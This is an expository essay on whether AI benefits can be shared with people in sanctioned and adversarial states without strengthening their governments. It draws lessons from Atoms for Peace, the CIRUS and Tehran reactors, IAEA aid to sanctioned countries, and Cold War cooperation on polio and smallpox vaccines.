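# Sharing the Benefits of Advanced AI with Sanctioned and Adversarial States

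## The promise of shared benefits and the problem of hostile governments

AI benefit sharing means deliberate efforts to widen or speed up international access to the economic and social gains from artificial intelligence. AI companies, governments and researchers have promised or proposed it, usually for everyone. About 300 million people live in Iran, Russia, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela, all under broad sanctions, and another 1.4 billion live in China, which the United States treats as its main rival in AI. The promises rarely mention these people, and it is unclear whether anyone could keep such a promise to them without strengthening their rulers.

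Suppose a rural clinic in a sanctioned country has one doctor, no radiologist and many patients who speak a minority language. A general-purpose AI model could help the doctor read X-rays, talk to patients and write referral letters. The security ministry could use the same model to transcribe tapped phone calls, translate them from the minority language and sort the callers by what they said about the government. Both jobs draw on the same skills, so a provider cannot offer a version that can translate for the doctor but not for the ministry. If the provider cuts off the country, both lose access, though a ministry with money and contacts abroad has a better chance than a rural doctor of regaining it.

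### What there is to share

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) sorts the proposals by whether they would share the resources for building AI, access to finished systems, or money.

Resources include computing power, data, trained people and knowledge of how to train a model. They depend on one another, since chips are of little use to a country without engineers. They also differ in how much control the giver keeps. A cloud company can adjust or withdraw the computing time it grants, but exported chips and the knowledge engineers have gained stay in the receiving country.

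Access means using a model that someone else built. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Most people reach them through hosted access, where the model runs on the provider's servers and the provider can log, filter and cut off its use. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, which suits a clinic with a bad internet connection. It also suits a government ministry, because nobody else can see how the ministry uses its copy or take it back.

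Financial proceeds are a share of AI companies' profits, or of the taxes on them. Under the Windfall Clause, one proposal that Dennis and colleagues discuss, companies would commit in advance to donate part of any profits above a very high threshold. Cash is the most flexible thing to give because the recipient can spend it on whatever is most needed, but that also makes the choice of recipient matter more. Dennis and colleagues expect worries about transparency and political interference if the money goes through local governments, and about outsiders deciding a country's priorities if it bypasses them.

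A later definition, in *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025), limits benefit sharing to the fair distribution of AI's gains "under conditions of safety". The framework makes the non-proliferation of dangerous capabilities one of its three pillars. Both works focus mainly on poorer countries, which only partly overlap with the countries under sanctions. The World Bank classes North Korea as low-income and, since 2024, Russia as high-income.

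### Sanctioned states and adversarial states

A sanctioned state is one whose government, economy or officials are under legal trade or financial restrictions imposed by the United Nations or other states. An adversarial state is one that the provider of a benefit treats as a military or strategic rival. The United States sanctions Iran and also treats it as a rival. Washington now supports Venezuela's government but still sanctions it, and treats China as a rival but has not placed it under comprehensive sanctions.

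The list of countries under broad sanctions has changed a good deal since the start of 2025. The list below is current as of early December 2026.

- Iran is under a near-total US embargo and, on most governments' reading, UN sanctions as well. The UN measures came back in September 2025, after France, Britain and Germany accused Tehran of violating the 2015 nuclear deal. Russia and China say the deal had already ended them. In September 2026 the two vetoed an extension of the mandate for independent monitoring, as Nichols reported in *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran* (2026). The United States then began to press for a new monitoring body, according to Massoud's *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026).
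- Russia is under US, EU and British sanctions on its banks, energy companies, arms makers and officials, most of them dating from after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022. They reach much of the economy but fall short of a ban on all trade. There are no UN sanctions, since Russia has a veto in the Security Council. The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which runs most American sanctions, took some names off its Russia list in September 2026, in OFAC's *Russia-related Designations Removals; Counter Narcotics Designation Removal* (2026).
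- North Korea has been under UN sanctions since its first nuclear test in 2006. The United States, the EU, Japan and South Korea add their own.
- Cuba is under a US embargo that dates from the early 1960s. The UN has no sanctions on it.
- Syria has left the list. The United States rolled back its sanctions in 2025, after the fall of Bashar al-Assad, and on 24 August 2026 it stopped designating Syria a state sponsor of terrorism. The same day it took Hay'at Tahrir al-Sham, the movement behind the new government, off its blacklist, according to the Treasury text in Mr. Sanctions' *August 24, 2026* (2026), a post on a sanctions blog.
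- Venezuela remains on it, with large exceptions. US forces captured President Nicolás Maduro on 3 January 2026, and Washington backed his vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, as acting president although she was then under US sanctions herself, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Venezuela's Post-Maduro Political Transition and U.S. Policy* (2026). In November the sanctions still blocked the state oil company while US licences allowed oil imports, as Martinez wrote in *Venezuela Sanctions Explained* (2026). Davis Polk's *Venezuela sanctions update*, a law firm's note from earlier in the year, found no sign of a general rollback like Syria's.

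With China, by contrast, the United States relies mainly on export controls, rules that require permission to send certain goods, software or technology abroad or provide them to foreigners. Japan and the Netherlands help enforce the controls that Dennis and colleagues describe, which cover advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Most trade outside the controlled categories is legal, and companies can pay for it through ordinary banks. An embargo on a trading partner of China's size would cost the United States far more than its embargo on Cuba has, and China's veto rules out UN sanctions.

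One American document from 2026 shows the difference in legal terms. OFAC's *General License No. 46E* allows established US companies to trade in Venezuelan oil. It excludes every transaction that involves a person located in Russia, Iran, North Korea or Cuba. Its exclusion for China is narrower, and covers entities in Venezuela or the United States that Chinese persons own, control or run as a joint venture. So an AI company that wants to serve a hospital in Tehran has to find a legal permission for almost any dealing at all. For a hospital in Shanghai, it has to check whether the particular item is under control. (The leading American AI companies have mostly kept their products out of both countries.)

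Sanctions on a whole country nearly always have some exceptions. A humanitarian exemption permits aid or basic goods that the sanctions would otherwise forbid. A general licence is a standing government permission for a class of transactions, so nobody has to apply individually. These exceptions are often narrower in practice than in law because of overcompliance, in which banks and firms refuse lawful business with a sanctioned country to avoid the cost or the legal risk.

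Governments can also withdraw permissions quickly. In July 2026 the United States revoked the licence that had authorised sales of Iranian oil, as AP reported in *US Revokes License that Authorized Sale of Iranian Oil* (2026). In August it suspended five general licences for Iran, covering certain educational activities, personal remittances, conferences, sport and academic exchange. OFAC's *Suspension of Certain Iranian Transactions and Sanctions Regulations General Licenses* (2026) gave those who relied on them until 8 September to wind down their activities. A presumption that OFAC would deny applications for individual licences followed on 10 September, with exceptions for cases such as risk to life, limb or environmental safety, according to the text in Mr. Sanctions' *September 10, 2026* (2026). Anyone who builds a service for Iranians under a general licence therefore risks losing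 that authorisation at about two weeks' notice.

### Five ways a benefit can strengthen a regime

The most familiar worry is diversion, a form of theft in which a regime or its allies take goods or money that outsiders meant for the population. For example, chips meant for a university hospital might end up in an army laboratory, or security officers might use a hospital's passwords to log in to a hosted model. Diversion leaves traces because something is missing from where it should be, and an inspector who can count the chips can notice the loss.

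Substitution leaves no such trace, because all the goods arrive and all the patients receive them. The regime cuts its own spending on what outsiders now supply and uses the savings elsewhere.

Another concern is dual-use capability, which serves both civilian and military or repressive purposes, as in the example of the clinic and the ministry. Dennis and colleagues warn that advanced AI may enable intrusive state surveillance and help states and others to develop weapons. Training programmes carry this risk as much as hardware does, because an engineer who learns to build a speech recogniser for farmers also learns most of what a wiretapping service needs.

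A regime can also gain by deciding who receives the benefit. Officials can give AI tutors to schools in loyal provinces and withhold them from a region that has protested, or use registration for a health service to find out where people live. Even if the total supply is what the donors intended, people have a new reason to stay on good terms with the authorities. Dennis and colleagues leave open which institutions should distribute AI's benefits inside a country with weak governance. In a repressive state, the regime tends to control the institutions with the widest reach.

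Credit and fees are the last of the five. State television can present a foreign health programme as the leader's gift, and the treasury can tax the programme's staff, charge duty on its equipment or make it exchange money at an unfavourable official rate. Fees are hard to prevent even under strict supervision. The Venezuelan oil licence, for example, requires payments to blocked persons to go into accounts under US Treasury instruction, but exempts local taxes, permits and fees.

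Providers have two main defences, and neither covers all five. Safeguards, in the nuclear field where the term comes from, are inspections and accounting that check whether material supplied or declared for peaceful use stays in peaceful use. They work against diversion but not against substitution, where all the material stays in its declared use. Conditionality means that the provider withholds a benefit if the recipient breaks the agreed terms. It can in principle address any of the five, but only while the provider still has something to withhold, so it suits hosted access much better than an open-weight model. It also penalises civilian users, such as clinics, for what their government did.

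### An invented example: medicine

In a made-up example of substitution, a state spends 100 a year on medicine, and outsiders begin giving medicine worth another 60. In response, the state cuts its own spending to 60. Patients now get medicine worth 120, which is 20 more than before, and the treasury has an extra 40. Nothing was stolen, and an auditor who followed every donated box from the port to the pharmacy would report that all 60 reached the sick.

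If the state cuts its spending by *c*, the treasury gains *c* and patients gain the rest of the 60 that came in, or 60 − *c*.

| Cut in state spending | Total spent on medicine | Patients' gain | Treasury's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 160 | 60 | 0 |
| 20 | 140 | 40 | 20 |
| 40 | 120 | 20 | 40 |
| 60 | 100 | 0 | 60 |
| 80 | 80 | −20 | 80 |

If the government cuts its own spending by 60, the aid is in effect a cash grant to the government, and if it cuts 80, patients are worse off than they were before the aid.

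The effect of the aid therefore depends on what the state would have spent without it, which outsiders cannot observe. The cut may not appear in the budget. Suppose the government had planned to raise its spending from 100 to 140, but left it at 100 when it heard of the aid. Patients get 160 instead of 140, and the treasury keeps 40. The result is the same as in the original case.

However, a state cannot cut more than it spends. If this one had spent only 10 on medicine, the treasury could have saved at most 10 and patients would have gained at least 50. Aid is therefore hardest for a regime to turn into money when it supplies something the regime was providing almost none of and had no plans to provide. An AI system that brings diagnosis to villages without a doctor frees little public money. The same system could free a lot in the capital's hospitals, where it replaces specialists on the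 state payroll, even if no money crosses the border.

The government might spend the 40 its treasury gains on roads or a police force, or use it to reduce the deficit, so the gain does not necessarily fund repression. How much it should worry a donor depends on what this government would do with an additional 40.

### What the population gains and what the regime gains

Any attempt to get a benefit to people under a hostile government can be judged by what the population gained and what the regime gained. Both gains have to be measured against what would have happened otherwise, which a count of deliveries doesn't show.

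In the medicine example, one side's gain is the other's loss because there is a fixed 60 to divide. AI models mostly do not work that way. The clinic and the ministry can both get the full benefit of a model at once, so a large gain for patients is no evidence that the regime gained little. Refusing access, however, can harm a population greatly while hardly affecting rulers who have other suppliers. If those rulers control what still gets in, scarcity may make people depend on them more.

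## Atoms for Peace: civilian nuclear technology and weapons programmes

Atoms for Peace was an American programme, begun in the 1950s, that gave other countries civilian nuclear technology in return for a promise not to use it for weapons. Some AI benefit-sharing proposals take it as a model. There are now decades of evidence on what the recipient governments did with the technology, including some that later became enemies of the United States.

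The hardest part of making a nuclear bomb is getting the material, either several kilograms of plutonium or a few tens of kilograms of highly enriched uranium, and civilian nuclear technology can produce both. Uranium-fuelled reactors make plutonium as they run, and a chemical process called reprocessing can separate it from the used fuel. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that splits most easily, from 0.7 percent in natural uranium to between 3 and 5 percent for most power stations and about 90 percent for a weapon. A plant that makes power-station fuel can also make weapons material if its operators rearrange the machines or run the uranium through again.

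### The offer and the bargain

On 8 December 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower proposed to the UN General Assembly that the nuclear powers, including the Soviet Union, hand over part of their uranium and fissile material to a new international agency. The agency would store the material and allot it to other countries for farming, medicine and electricity. *Updating the 'Atoms for Peace' bargain for the new nuclear age* (Nephew and Bowen, 2025) describes the speech as an attempt to design a system for the spread of nuclear technology, which people at the time considered inevitable. The pooled stockpile remained small. The United States shared the technology mostly through bilateral agreements, and the Soviet Union did the same with its own allies.

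Governments approved the statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1956, and the agency opened in Vienna the following year. Article II requires it to "accelerate and enlarge the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity" and to ensure, as far as it can, that its help serves no military purpose. The same organisation therefore promotes and inspects nuclear technology. Nephew and Bowen think the drafters strongly favoured the use of nuclear technology over its control.

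France and China then tested their own bombs, and the superpowers wanted firmer terms. This led to the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968. Under the treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to seek them and accept IAEA safeguards on their nuclear material. In return, all parties undertake to cooperate with them on peaceful uses (Article IV) and to pursue disarmament.

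Article IV of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does not distinguish between kinds of government. The treaty's conditions concern only weapons, so a dictatorship that accepts safeguards has the same claim to peaceful technology as a democracy, and it can use the resulting electricity or prestige however it likes.

Even on weapons, the treaty leaves two large gaps. It allows any member to enrich uranium and reprocess fuel, so a country can come very close to having bomb material without breaking the rules. The original safeguards mainly checked what a government had declared, so they were little use for finding what it had left out. The IAEA later wrote an Additional Protocol that gives inspectors more information and wider access, but governments can decline to sign it.

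Nephew and Bowen still judge that the bargain has achieved a lot. By their count the treaty has 191 members, the number of nuclear-armed states has stayed fairly low, and none of those states developed its weapons while a member. North Korea is a borderline case for the last claim, because it separated plutonium as a member, announced its withdrawal in 2003 after a 1994 reactor deal had collapsed, and tested a bomb in 2006.

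### CIRUS and India's 1974 test

In 1956 Canada agreed to give India a 40-megawatt research reactor as development aid. The United States sold India the heavy water, which slows neutrons so that a reactor can run on natural uranium. The reactor was named CIRUS, for Canada-India Reactor, US. India promised to use it only for peaceful purposes, but nobody had a right to inspect it, and the IAEA did not yet exist.

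CIRUS started up in 1960. It ran on natural uranium, which India could mine and make into fuel itself, so Canada could not later stop the reactor by refusing to sell fuel. India then built its own reprocessing plant nearby, using a method the United States had declassified in the 1950s. By the mid-1960s, the plant was separating plutonium from the reactor's used fuel.

A reactor of this type makes roughly one gram of plutonium a day for each megawatt of heat. At full power, CIRUS would therefore have made about 40 grams a day, or 10 kilograms in 250 days, compared with the 6 kilograms or so needed for India's first bomb.

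In 1971 Prime Minister Pierre Trudeau wrote to Indira Gandhi that Canada would regard any nuclear explosion as a breach of Canada's agreement with India, but she rejected that interpretation. On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device in the Rajasthan desert. Fuhrmann, in *Iran's Nuclear Program*, notes that its plutonium came from the Canadian-supplied reactor. India called the test a "peaceful nuclear explosion" and said it had kept its word. That description was less absurd than it sounds now, because the United States had spent years promoting nuclear explosions as a way to dig canals and harbours.

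Canada suspended its nuclear help within days of India's 1974 nuclear test and ended it in 1976. CIRUS, the research reactor Canada had supplied, still ran until 2010. The cut-off mainly hurt India's civilian power programme, where a half-built reactor of Canadian design in Rajasthan took years longer to finish. Supplier countries also formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group to agree on common export rules.

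India might well have built the bomb without CIRUS. It had many capable physicists, it had never signed the NPT, and in 1985 it started up a larger reactor of the same general kind, which it had built itself. But CIRUS probably brought the first test forward by some years, a considerable gain for a weapons programme, even though the reactor never left the site where the Canadians had installed it.

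### The Tehran Research Reactor

The United States gave Iran civilian nuclear help from 1957 to 1979, when the two countries were allies. According to Fuhrmann, the United States wanted to strengthen the alliance and influence Iranian policy on oil prices. It supplied the 5-megawatt Tehran Research Reactor, which started up in 1967, and enriched uranium to fuel it. It also supplied hot cells, shielded chambers in which technicians handle intensely radioactive material by remote control. The terms were much stricter than India's. Iran joined the NPT, and from 1974 the IAEA had the right to inspect all its declared nuclear material.

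The government that took power in the 1979 revolution inherited the reactor. Between 1988 and 1992, Iranian scientists secretly irradiated uranium pellets in it, which turned a little of the uranium into plutonium, and chemically separated some of that plutonium. Iran should have reported the work to the IAEA, but admitted it only in 2003, under questioning.

The experiments yielded far less than a gram of plutonium, while the IAEA uses 8 kilograms as its benchmark for one bomb, but they gave Iran practice in producing it. The safeguards worked as intended for the American fuel, which inspectors could count. They missed the pellets because Iran had never declared using them in the experiments.

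The reactor had civilian uses as well. It made isotopes for scans and cancer treatment, and Iranian officials have said that about 850,000 patients a year depended on them. The United States stopped supplying fuel after the revolution, and Argentina sold Iran a new load that arrived in 1993. When that began to run out in 2009, Iran and the Western powers discussed exchanging much of Iran's low-enriched uranium for reactor fuel. The talks failed, and in February 2010 Iran began to enrich uranium to nearly 20 percent, citing the patients who depended on the reactor. Enriching natural uranium to 20 percent takes about nine tenths of the work needed to reach weapons grade.

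A medical reactor thus gave the regime a respectable reason for its most sensitive activity, enriching uranium. But Iran's enrichment technology came largely through the smuggling network of Abdul Qadeer Khan, the Pakistani metallurgist, whose customers also included Libya and North Korea. Khan could still have sold centrifuges to Iran if the Americans had never built the Tehran reactor.

Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged every enrichment plant except one at Isfahan, whose condition nobody outside Iran knows, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). A second war began on 28 February 2026, and nuclear facilities were hit again, Hürriyet Daily News reported in *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. By November, IAEA inspectors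 had still not returned to the sites bombed in 2025 and could not say what had happened to 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, potentially enough for ten bombs if enriched further. Iran told the IAEA that it could not discuss monitoring while the American president was threatening new attacks, according to the Associated Press in *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (2026).

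Iranian members of parliament were meanwhile debating whether to leave the treaty, Euronews reported in *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026). In *Taking a sledgehammer to the nuclear nonproliferation regime* (2026), the physicist Frank von Hippel and the former Iranian negotiator Seyed Hossein Mousavian argue that the military threats are a cause of the danger, because any country facing them would want a deterrent of its own.

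### How often civilian aid leads to weapons

We cannot infer from India and Iran how often civilian nuclear technology contributes to weapons programmes, because these cases are famous for having gone wrong. Several political scientists have looked for a pattern across all countries and reached different conclusions.

In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) collected more than 2,000 agreements signed between 1950 and 2000 in which one state offered another nuclear technology, materials or know-how for peaceful use. Countries that received such help were more likely to start weapons programmes and more likely to succeed in building a bomb, especially if they faced security threats. The link held even for seemingly harmless help, such as training scientists or supplying a research reactor. Fuhrmann added case studies of India and Pakistan and concluded that "proliferation-proof" assistance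 does not exist.

A correlation like this has several possible explanations. The aid may have made weapons cheaper and therefore more tempting, which is Fuhrmann's view. But a government that already wanted a bomb had a good reason to sign civilian agreements. Suppliers' choice of recipients may also explain the correlation. In a separate article, Fuhrmann argues that states give nuclear aid to strengthen their allies and the enemies of their enemies. These countries often face serious threats and might have wanted a bomb without any aid. Researchers can adjust for recorded wars and alliances, but not for an intention that a government kept secret.

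Another problem is that only ten states have ever built nuclear weapons, so even with thousands of agreements in the comparison, a few judgements about when a particular programme began can affect the result. An agreement is also only a promise of help, and some led to a reactor while others led to very little.

*Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, 2010) is an exchange of letters that challenges Fuhrmann's article and includes his reply. In *Exporting the Bomb*, published the same year, Matthew Kroenig instead tied proliferation to what he called sensitive assistance, meaning help with weapon designs, bomb material, or plants for enrichment and reprocessing. If Kroenig is right, suppliers can refuse a small class of transfers and share most of the rest fairly safely, but if Fuhrmann is right, the training courses are also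 a risk.

In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow found that states which received IAEA help with the fuel cycle, the chain of work from uranium mining to reprocessing, were more likely to pursue or acquire nuclear weapons. This is how Miller summarises their result in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017). Studying IAEA aid removes part of the selection problem, because the agency does not favour allies as a government does. But member states choose what help to request, and one that is planning a bomb has more reason than most to ask about the fuel cycle. The finding may therefore be more useful as a warning sign than as a measure of the harm done by the aid.

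Miller finds that states with power reactors, whether running or under construction, were not significantly more likely than others to pursue nuclear weapons. Among states with a weapons programme, those with power reactors were not significantly more likely to succeed. Miller accepts that a power programme makes a bomb technically easier to build, but argues that it also makes building one politically harder. Foreign firms and intelligence agencies see more of what a country is doing when it buys reactor parts, and power stations usually come with safeguards. A country that depends on imported fuel and equipment also loses more if other states impose sanctions.

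With so few weapons programmes to study, a moderate effect could easily go undetected, so "not significantly more likely" does not mean that there was no effect. The raw counts still fit Miller's argument. About thirty countries generate nuclear power and most of them have no nuclear weapons, while Israel has nuclear weapons but no nuclear power station.

Much of the apparent conflict arises because Miller and Fuhrmann counted different things. Neither CIRUS nor the Tehran reactor was built to make electricity, so Miller would not count either as an energy programme, while the agreements Fuhrmann counted cover research reactors and training. Power stations could seldom lead to bombs even if research reactors and expertise sometimes do. A power station is large, takes a decade to build and ties its owner to a supplier, and none of this applies to a trained chemist.

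Miller's argument about sanctions is also weaker for a country that other states have already cut off, because it has less to lose. Bushehr, Iran's only nuclear power station, gives mild support to the idea that dependence on a foreign supplier helps. It runs on Russian fuel, and it is the only Iranian facility that the IAEA has inspected since the strikes of June 2025. But the strikes did not hit Bushehr, so Iran's objection to opening the bombed sites to inspectors did not apply there.

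### What the IAEA gave to sanctioned states

Most of the agreements in Fuhrmann's data were between states on reasonable terms with each other. But the IAEA's technical cooperation programme has for decades helped countries under American sanctions, with the United States paying about a quarter of the cost. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, examined the programme in *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2009).

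From 1997 to 2007 the agency approved 111 projects for Cuba, Iran, Sudan and Syria, four countries that the United States listed at the time as state sponsors of terrorism. The aid came to $55.7 million.

| Country | Aid received, 1997 to 2007 |
|---|---|
| Iran | $15.6 million |
| Syria | $14.5 million |
| Cuba | $13.7 million |
| Sudan | $11.9 million |

Those four countries had a total of roughly 130 to 140 million people, so the aid was worth about four cents per person a year. Iran's share averaged $1.4 million a year, when it was earning tens of billions from oil. None of the four governments could have saved much by letting the IAEA pay instead. The worry was about what the equipment and training could be used to do, which is hard to judge from their price.

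The head of the programme told GAO that "there are no good countries and there are no bad countries" in it. Her staff judged requests on technical merit and the country's development priorities, and she thought it more important to involve as many countries as possible than to exclude some for political reasons. Other officials said that they had no power under the statute to cut a country off, even one that had broken its safeguards obligations. Only the member states could do that, through the agency's 35-member Board of Governors or the UN Security Council.

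This made the programme slow to react. The board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations in September 2005, but Iran's projects continued without restriction until February 2007, after the Security Council had acted. The council's resolution allowed IAEA aid to Iran mainly for food, farming, medicine, safety and other humanitarian purposes. In 2008 the board approved a study of whether Syria could build a nuclear power station, while the agency was still investigating claims that Syria had secretly built a reactor. The United States objected at first, but let the project through after the IAEA promised to monitor it closely.

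The case for this openness was practical as well as principled. IAEA officials told GAO that aid kept countries involved in the agency, including in its safeguards, and American diplomats made a similar argument for paying their full share. A country that gets nothing from the IAEA has less reason to let its inspectors in. GAO did not test whether the aid had increased cooperation, and Iran's record suggests that it had little effect there.

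### How well outsiders could check the projects

Between 1998 and 2006, American nuclear weapons laboratories reviewed 1,565 proposals that countries had submitted to the IAEA, looking for anything that could help a weapons programme. For 1,519 of them, or 97 percent, the reviewers had only the title, because the IAEA kept the details confidential between itself and the requesting country.

The title of a request might reveal little about the project's military potential. In 2006, Iran submitted a request to the agency titled "Strengthening Safety Capabilities for the Construction of a Research Reactor". The reactor, at Arak, was a heavy-water design like CIRUS, and therefore a potential source of plutonium for weapons. Iran said the reactor would produce medical isotopes. The agency's staff approved the request, but the United States and other members objected, and the Board of Governors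 refused it.

The refusal kept the IAEA from helping with a dangerous project, but Iran went on building the reactor until the 2015 nuclear deal, under which it removed the core and filled it with concrete. Refusal alone also has a drawback, because safety advice is among the things one would most want the builders of any reactor to have.

The laboratories had some concern about 43 of the 1,565 proposals, and the IAEA approved at least 34 of these. The 43 included proposals on which the reviewers simply wanted more information, and some of the 34 may have been harmless. It is more troubling that nobody could tell, because the State Department could not produce any record of what it had done about the laboratories' concerns, except in the Arak case. The low number of warnings is not very reassuring either, since the reviewers had only titles to go on.

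From 2004, the IAEA's safeguards staff also reviewed the projects and the purchases made under them. The staff had much better information, but the agency would not share the results with governments or tell GAO how many proposals had caused concern.

People were harder to track than equipment. In 2007 the agency approved 126 fellows and scientific visitors from the four countries, including 48 from Cuba and 12 from Iran. It had no system for tracking where former fellows worked or whether their research was still peaceful.

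State Department officials said that none of the projects in these countries had been shown to contribute to a weapons programme. GAO answered that the department knew too little about the projects to be confident of that. Both statements can be true, and any gain to the four regimes remains unproven. Most projects had little to do with the fuel cycle, so the gain from them was probably small, but reviewers had trouble identifying the few that did.

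GAO suggested that Congress withhold part of the US contribution to the IAEA, in proportion to the agency's spending on state sponsors of terrorism. The United States already did this for Cuba. The State Department replied that the money went into a common fund, so other members' contributions would pay for the same projects. This is a form of the substitution problem, because a donor to a common fund can reduce its own payment without changing who gets the aid. Arms Control Today's *GAO Details Nuclear Aid to Terrorism Sponsors* reports that the department also feared the step would "anger states in the developing world".

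### What patients and farmers gained

Most of the programme's work had little to do with weapons. In 2007, 28 percent of its worldwide spending went to human health, 13 percent to food and agriculture, and less than 4 percent to nuclear power. Projects helped countries treat cancer with radiation, breed higher-yielding crops and control insect pests. One common method of pest control is to rear male insects, sterilise them with radiation and release them to mate without producing offspring. In the 1990s, this method eliminated tsetse flies, which spread a fatal cattle disease, from the main island of Zanzibar.

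A result as clear as Zanzibar's is an exception. The IAEA could not say how much good its projects did overall. Its 12 performance measures counted such things as new partnerships with other organisations and members that paid their dues, and none recorded how many more cancer patients received treatment. In 2007 the agency's internal auditor looked at a sample of projects and found that almost half of their performance measures had no baseline showing how bad the problem was before the project began. The IAEA also did not go back after two, three or five years to see whether a machine still worked or a laboratory still had staff.

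Outside reviewers of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) concluded in 2007 that its long partnership with the IAEA on nuclear methods in farming no longer gave a high return, and recommended that the FAO stop funding the two agencies' joint unit.

A radiotherapy machine can save lives in a country that has very few, but whether it gives patients more than they would otherwise have had depends on what the government would have bought itself. Cuba has a large public health service and might have bought some of the same equipment. Sudan spent far less on health, so outside help had less government spending to replace. GAO did not examine whether the aid replaced such spending, and the records needed to find out probably do not exist.

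After more than half a century, the IAEA could account much better for the money it had spent on sanctioned countries than for the benefit to the people living there. Critics could point to a reactor at Arak, while defenders had individual success stories but no count of patients.

### The terms that suppliers can still get

Recipients had expected electricity to be the main benefit of the bargain, but many were disappointed. Countries ordered several hundred reactors in the 1960s and 1970s, but high costs and serious accidents slowed construction. Nuclear power now provides about a tenth of the world's electricity. Nephew and Bowen argue that this has made governments less willing to accept the conditions attached to nuclear power.

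The United States has nonetheless tried to add conditions. After Khan's network was exposed, President George W. Bush proposed in 2004 that suppliers sell only to countries with an Additional Protocol, and that they stop transferring enrichment and reprocessing technology to countries that did not already have it. The Nuclear Suppliers Group did not adopt the proposals. Some governments refused new limits until Israel joined the NPT, and others thought the suppliers were already keeping too much for themselves.

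The United States then pursued the conditions country by country. Every American nuclear cooperation agreement signed since 2009 has made the Additional Protocol a condition of supply. The United Arab Emirates went further in 2009 and gave up enrichment and reprocessing, a step Fuhrmann has recommended asking of all customers. Taiwan later accepted similar limits, but few others have. Even the Emirates reserved the right to reconsider if a neighbour got better terms, and the 2013 and 2015 nuclear agreements with Iran, which accepted some Iranian enrichment, raised the question of whether that right applied.

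A customer who dislikes the American terms can buy from another supplier. Russia and China build reactors at home regularly, offer generous loans and negotiate through a single state-owned company. The last two reactors the United States finished, in Georgia, cost more than twice what their builders had planned. Nephew and Bowen conclude that Washington is in a weak position to demand more restraint than its competitors do.

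The United States may have begun to demand less in return for nuclear technology. In the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *What the US-Saudi Nuclear Deal Means for Global Nonproliferation*, Rachel Bronson, a specialist on Saudi Arabia, said the Trump administration's deal with that country did not seem to tie the Saudi nuclear programme, including any future enrichment, to international safeguards. She was relying on reports of the agreement's contents. If those reports are right, Saudi Arabia, which is on good terms with Washington, is getting nuclear technology under weaker conditions than Iran accepted in 1974.

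## Vaccines and medical technology across hostile borders

A dose of vaccine has few uses besides immunising one person, unlike a nuclear reactor, which can also make material for a bomb. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union worked together very successfully against both polio and smallpox while preparing for nuclear war with each other. During the COVID-19 pandemic, however, the governments of North Korea and Iran refused vaccines that outsiders were willing to supply.

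### Sabin's polio vaccine in the Soviet Union

In the 1950s Albert Sabin, a researcher in Cincinnati, developed three weakened strains of poliovirus that people could safely swallow. To test whether they prevented polio, he needed a very large number of children who were not yet immune. The United States had fewer of these children every year because doctors across the country had been using Jonas Salk's injected vaccine since 1955, after it did well in a trial on nearly two million American children. The Soviet Union had its own polio epidemics and was struggling to make enough of Salk's vaccine.

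The State Department and its Soviet counterpart agreed through back channels to let Sabin take his strains to the USSR, according to *Global Vaccinations*, and Soviet factories became the first to make the vaccine on an industrial scale. Sabin and Mikhail Chumakov, a virologist in Moscow, began their field trials with 20,000 children, according to *Fool’s-gold science*. *Vaccine Diplomacy* reports that the trials grew to 10 million children and eventually to 100 million people under 20.

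These large trials had no placebo group, so some of the fall in polio that followed might have happened anyway. But in 1959 the World Health Organization (WHO) sent the Yale virologist Dorothy Horstmann to check the work. Her favourable report helped persuade American officials, who began to license the vaccine in 1961. That year Japan, an American ally facing a polio epidemic, imported about 10 million doses from the Soviet Union.

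Sabin had given the Soviet Union the strains needed to make his vaccine, so Soviet factories could produce as much of it as they liked. The United States could not take the strains back, just as a company cannot recall an open-weight model. The risk was small, because the strains were harmless versions of a virus that already circulated in both countries. In return, American children got a vaccine that Soviet doctors had tested for safety on a scale no longer possible in the United States.

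### Smallpox eradication

Smallpox killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century, according to *40 Years without Smallpox*. The Soviet Union had eliminated it at home by 1936 through compulsory vaccination, but travellers kept bringing it back from Asia. *Re-assessing the Foundations* recounts that the WHO had treated the disease as a priority since its first assembly in 1948. In 1958 Viktor Zhdanov, the Soviet deputy health minister, proposed eradicating it worldwide, and the other member states agreed the next year.

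The United States was funding a campaign against malaria and at first showed little interest in smallpox. D. A. Henderson, the American doctor who later ran the smallpox programme, said in the interview *Lessons from the eradication of smallpox* that his country became involved indirectly. After American scientists tested a measles vaccine in Upper Volta, now Burkina Faso, neighbouring countries asked for it too, and Henderson's office suggested adding smallpox to the plan.

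Early smallpox campaigns often failed because the vaccine was bad. According to *Smallpox*, health workers in India and in West and Central Africa gave more vaccinations than there were people in the census, yet the disease remained widespread. Liquid vaccine spoiled quickly in the heat. The Soviet Union made a freeze-dried version that kept without refrigeration, and between 1958 and 1979 it donated about 1.4 billion doses, more than any other country. The United States provided money and many of the experts. The American company Wyeth waived its royalties on a forked needle that needed only a quarter as much vaccine per person.

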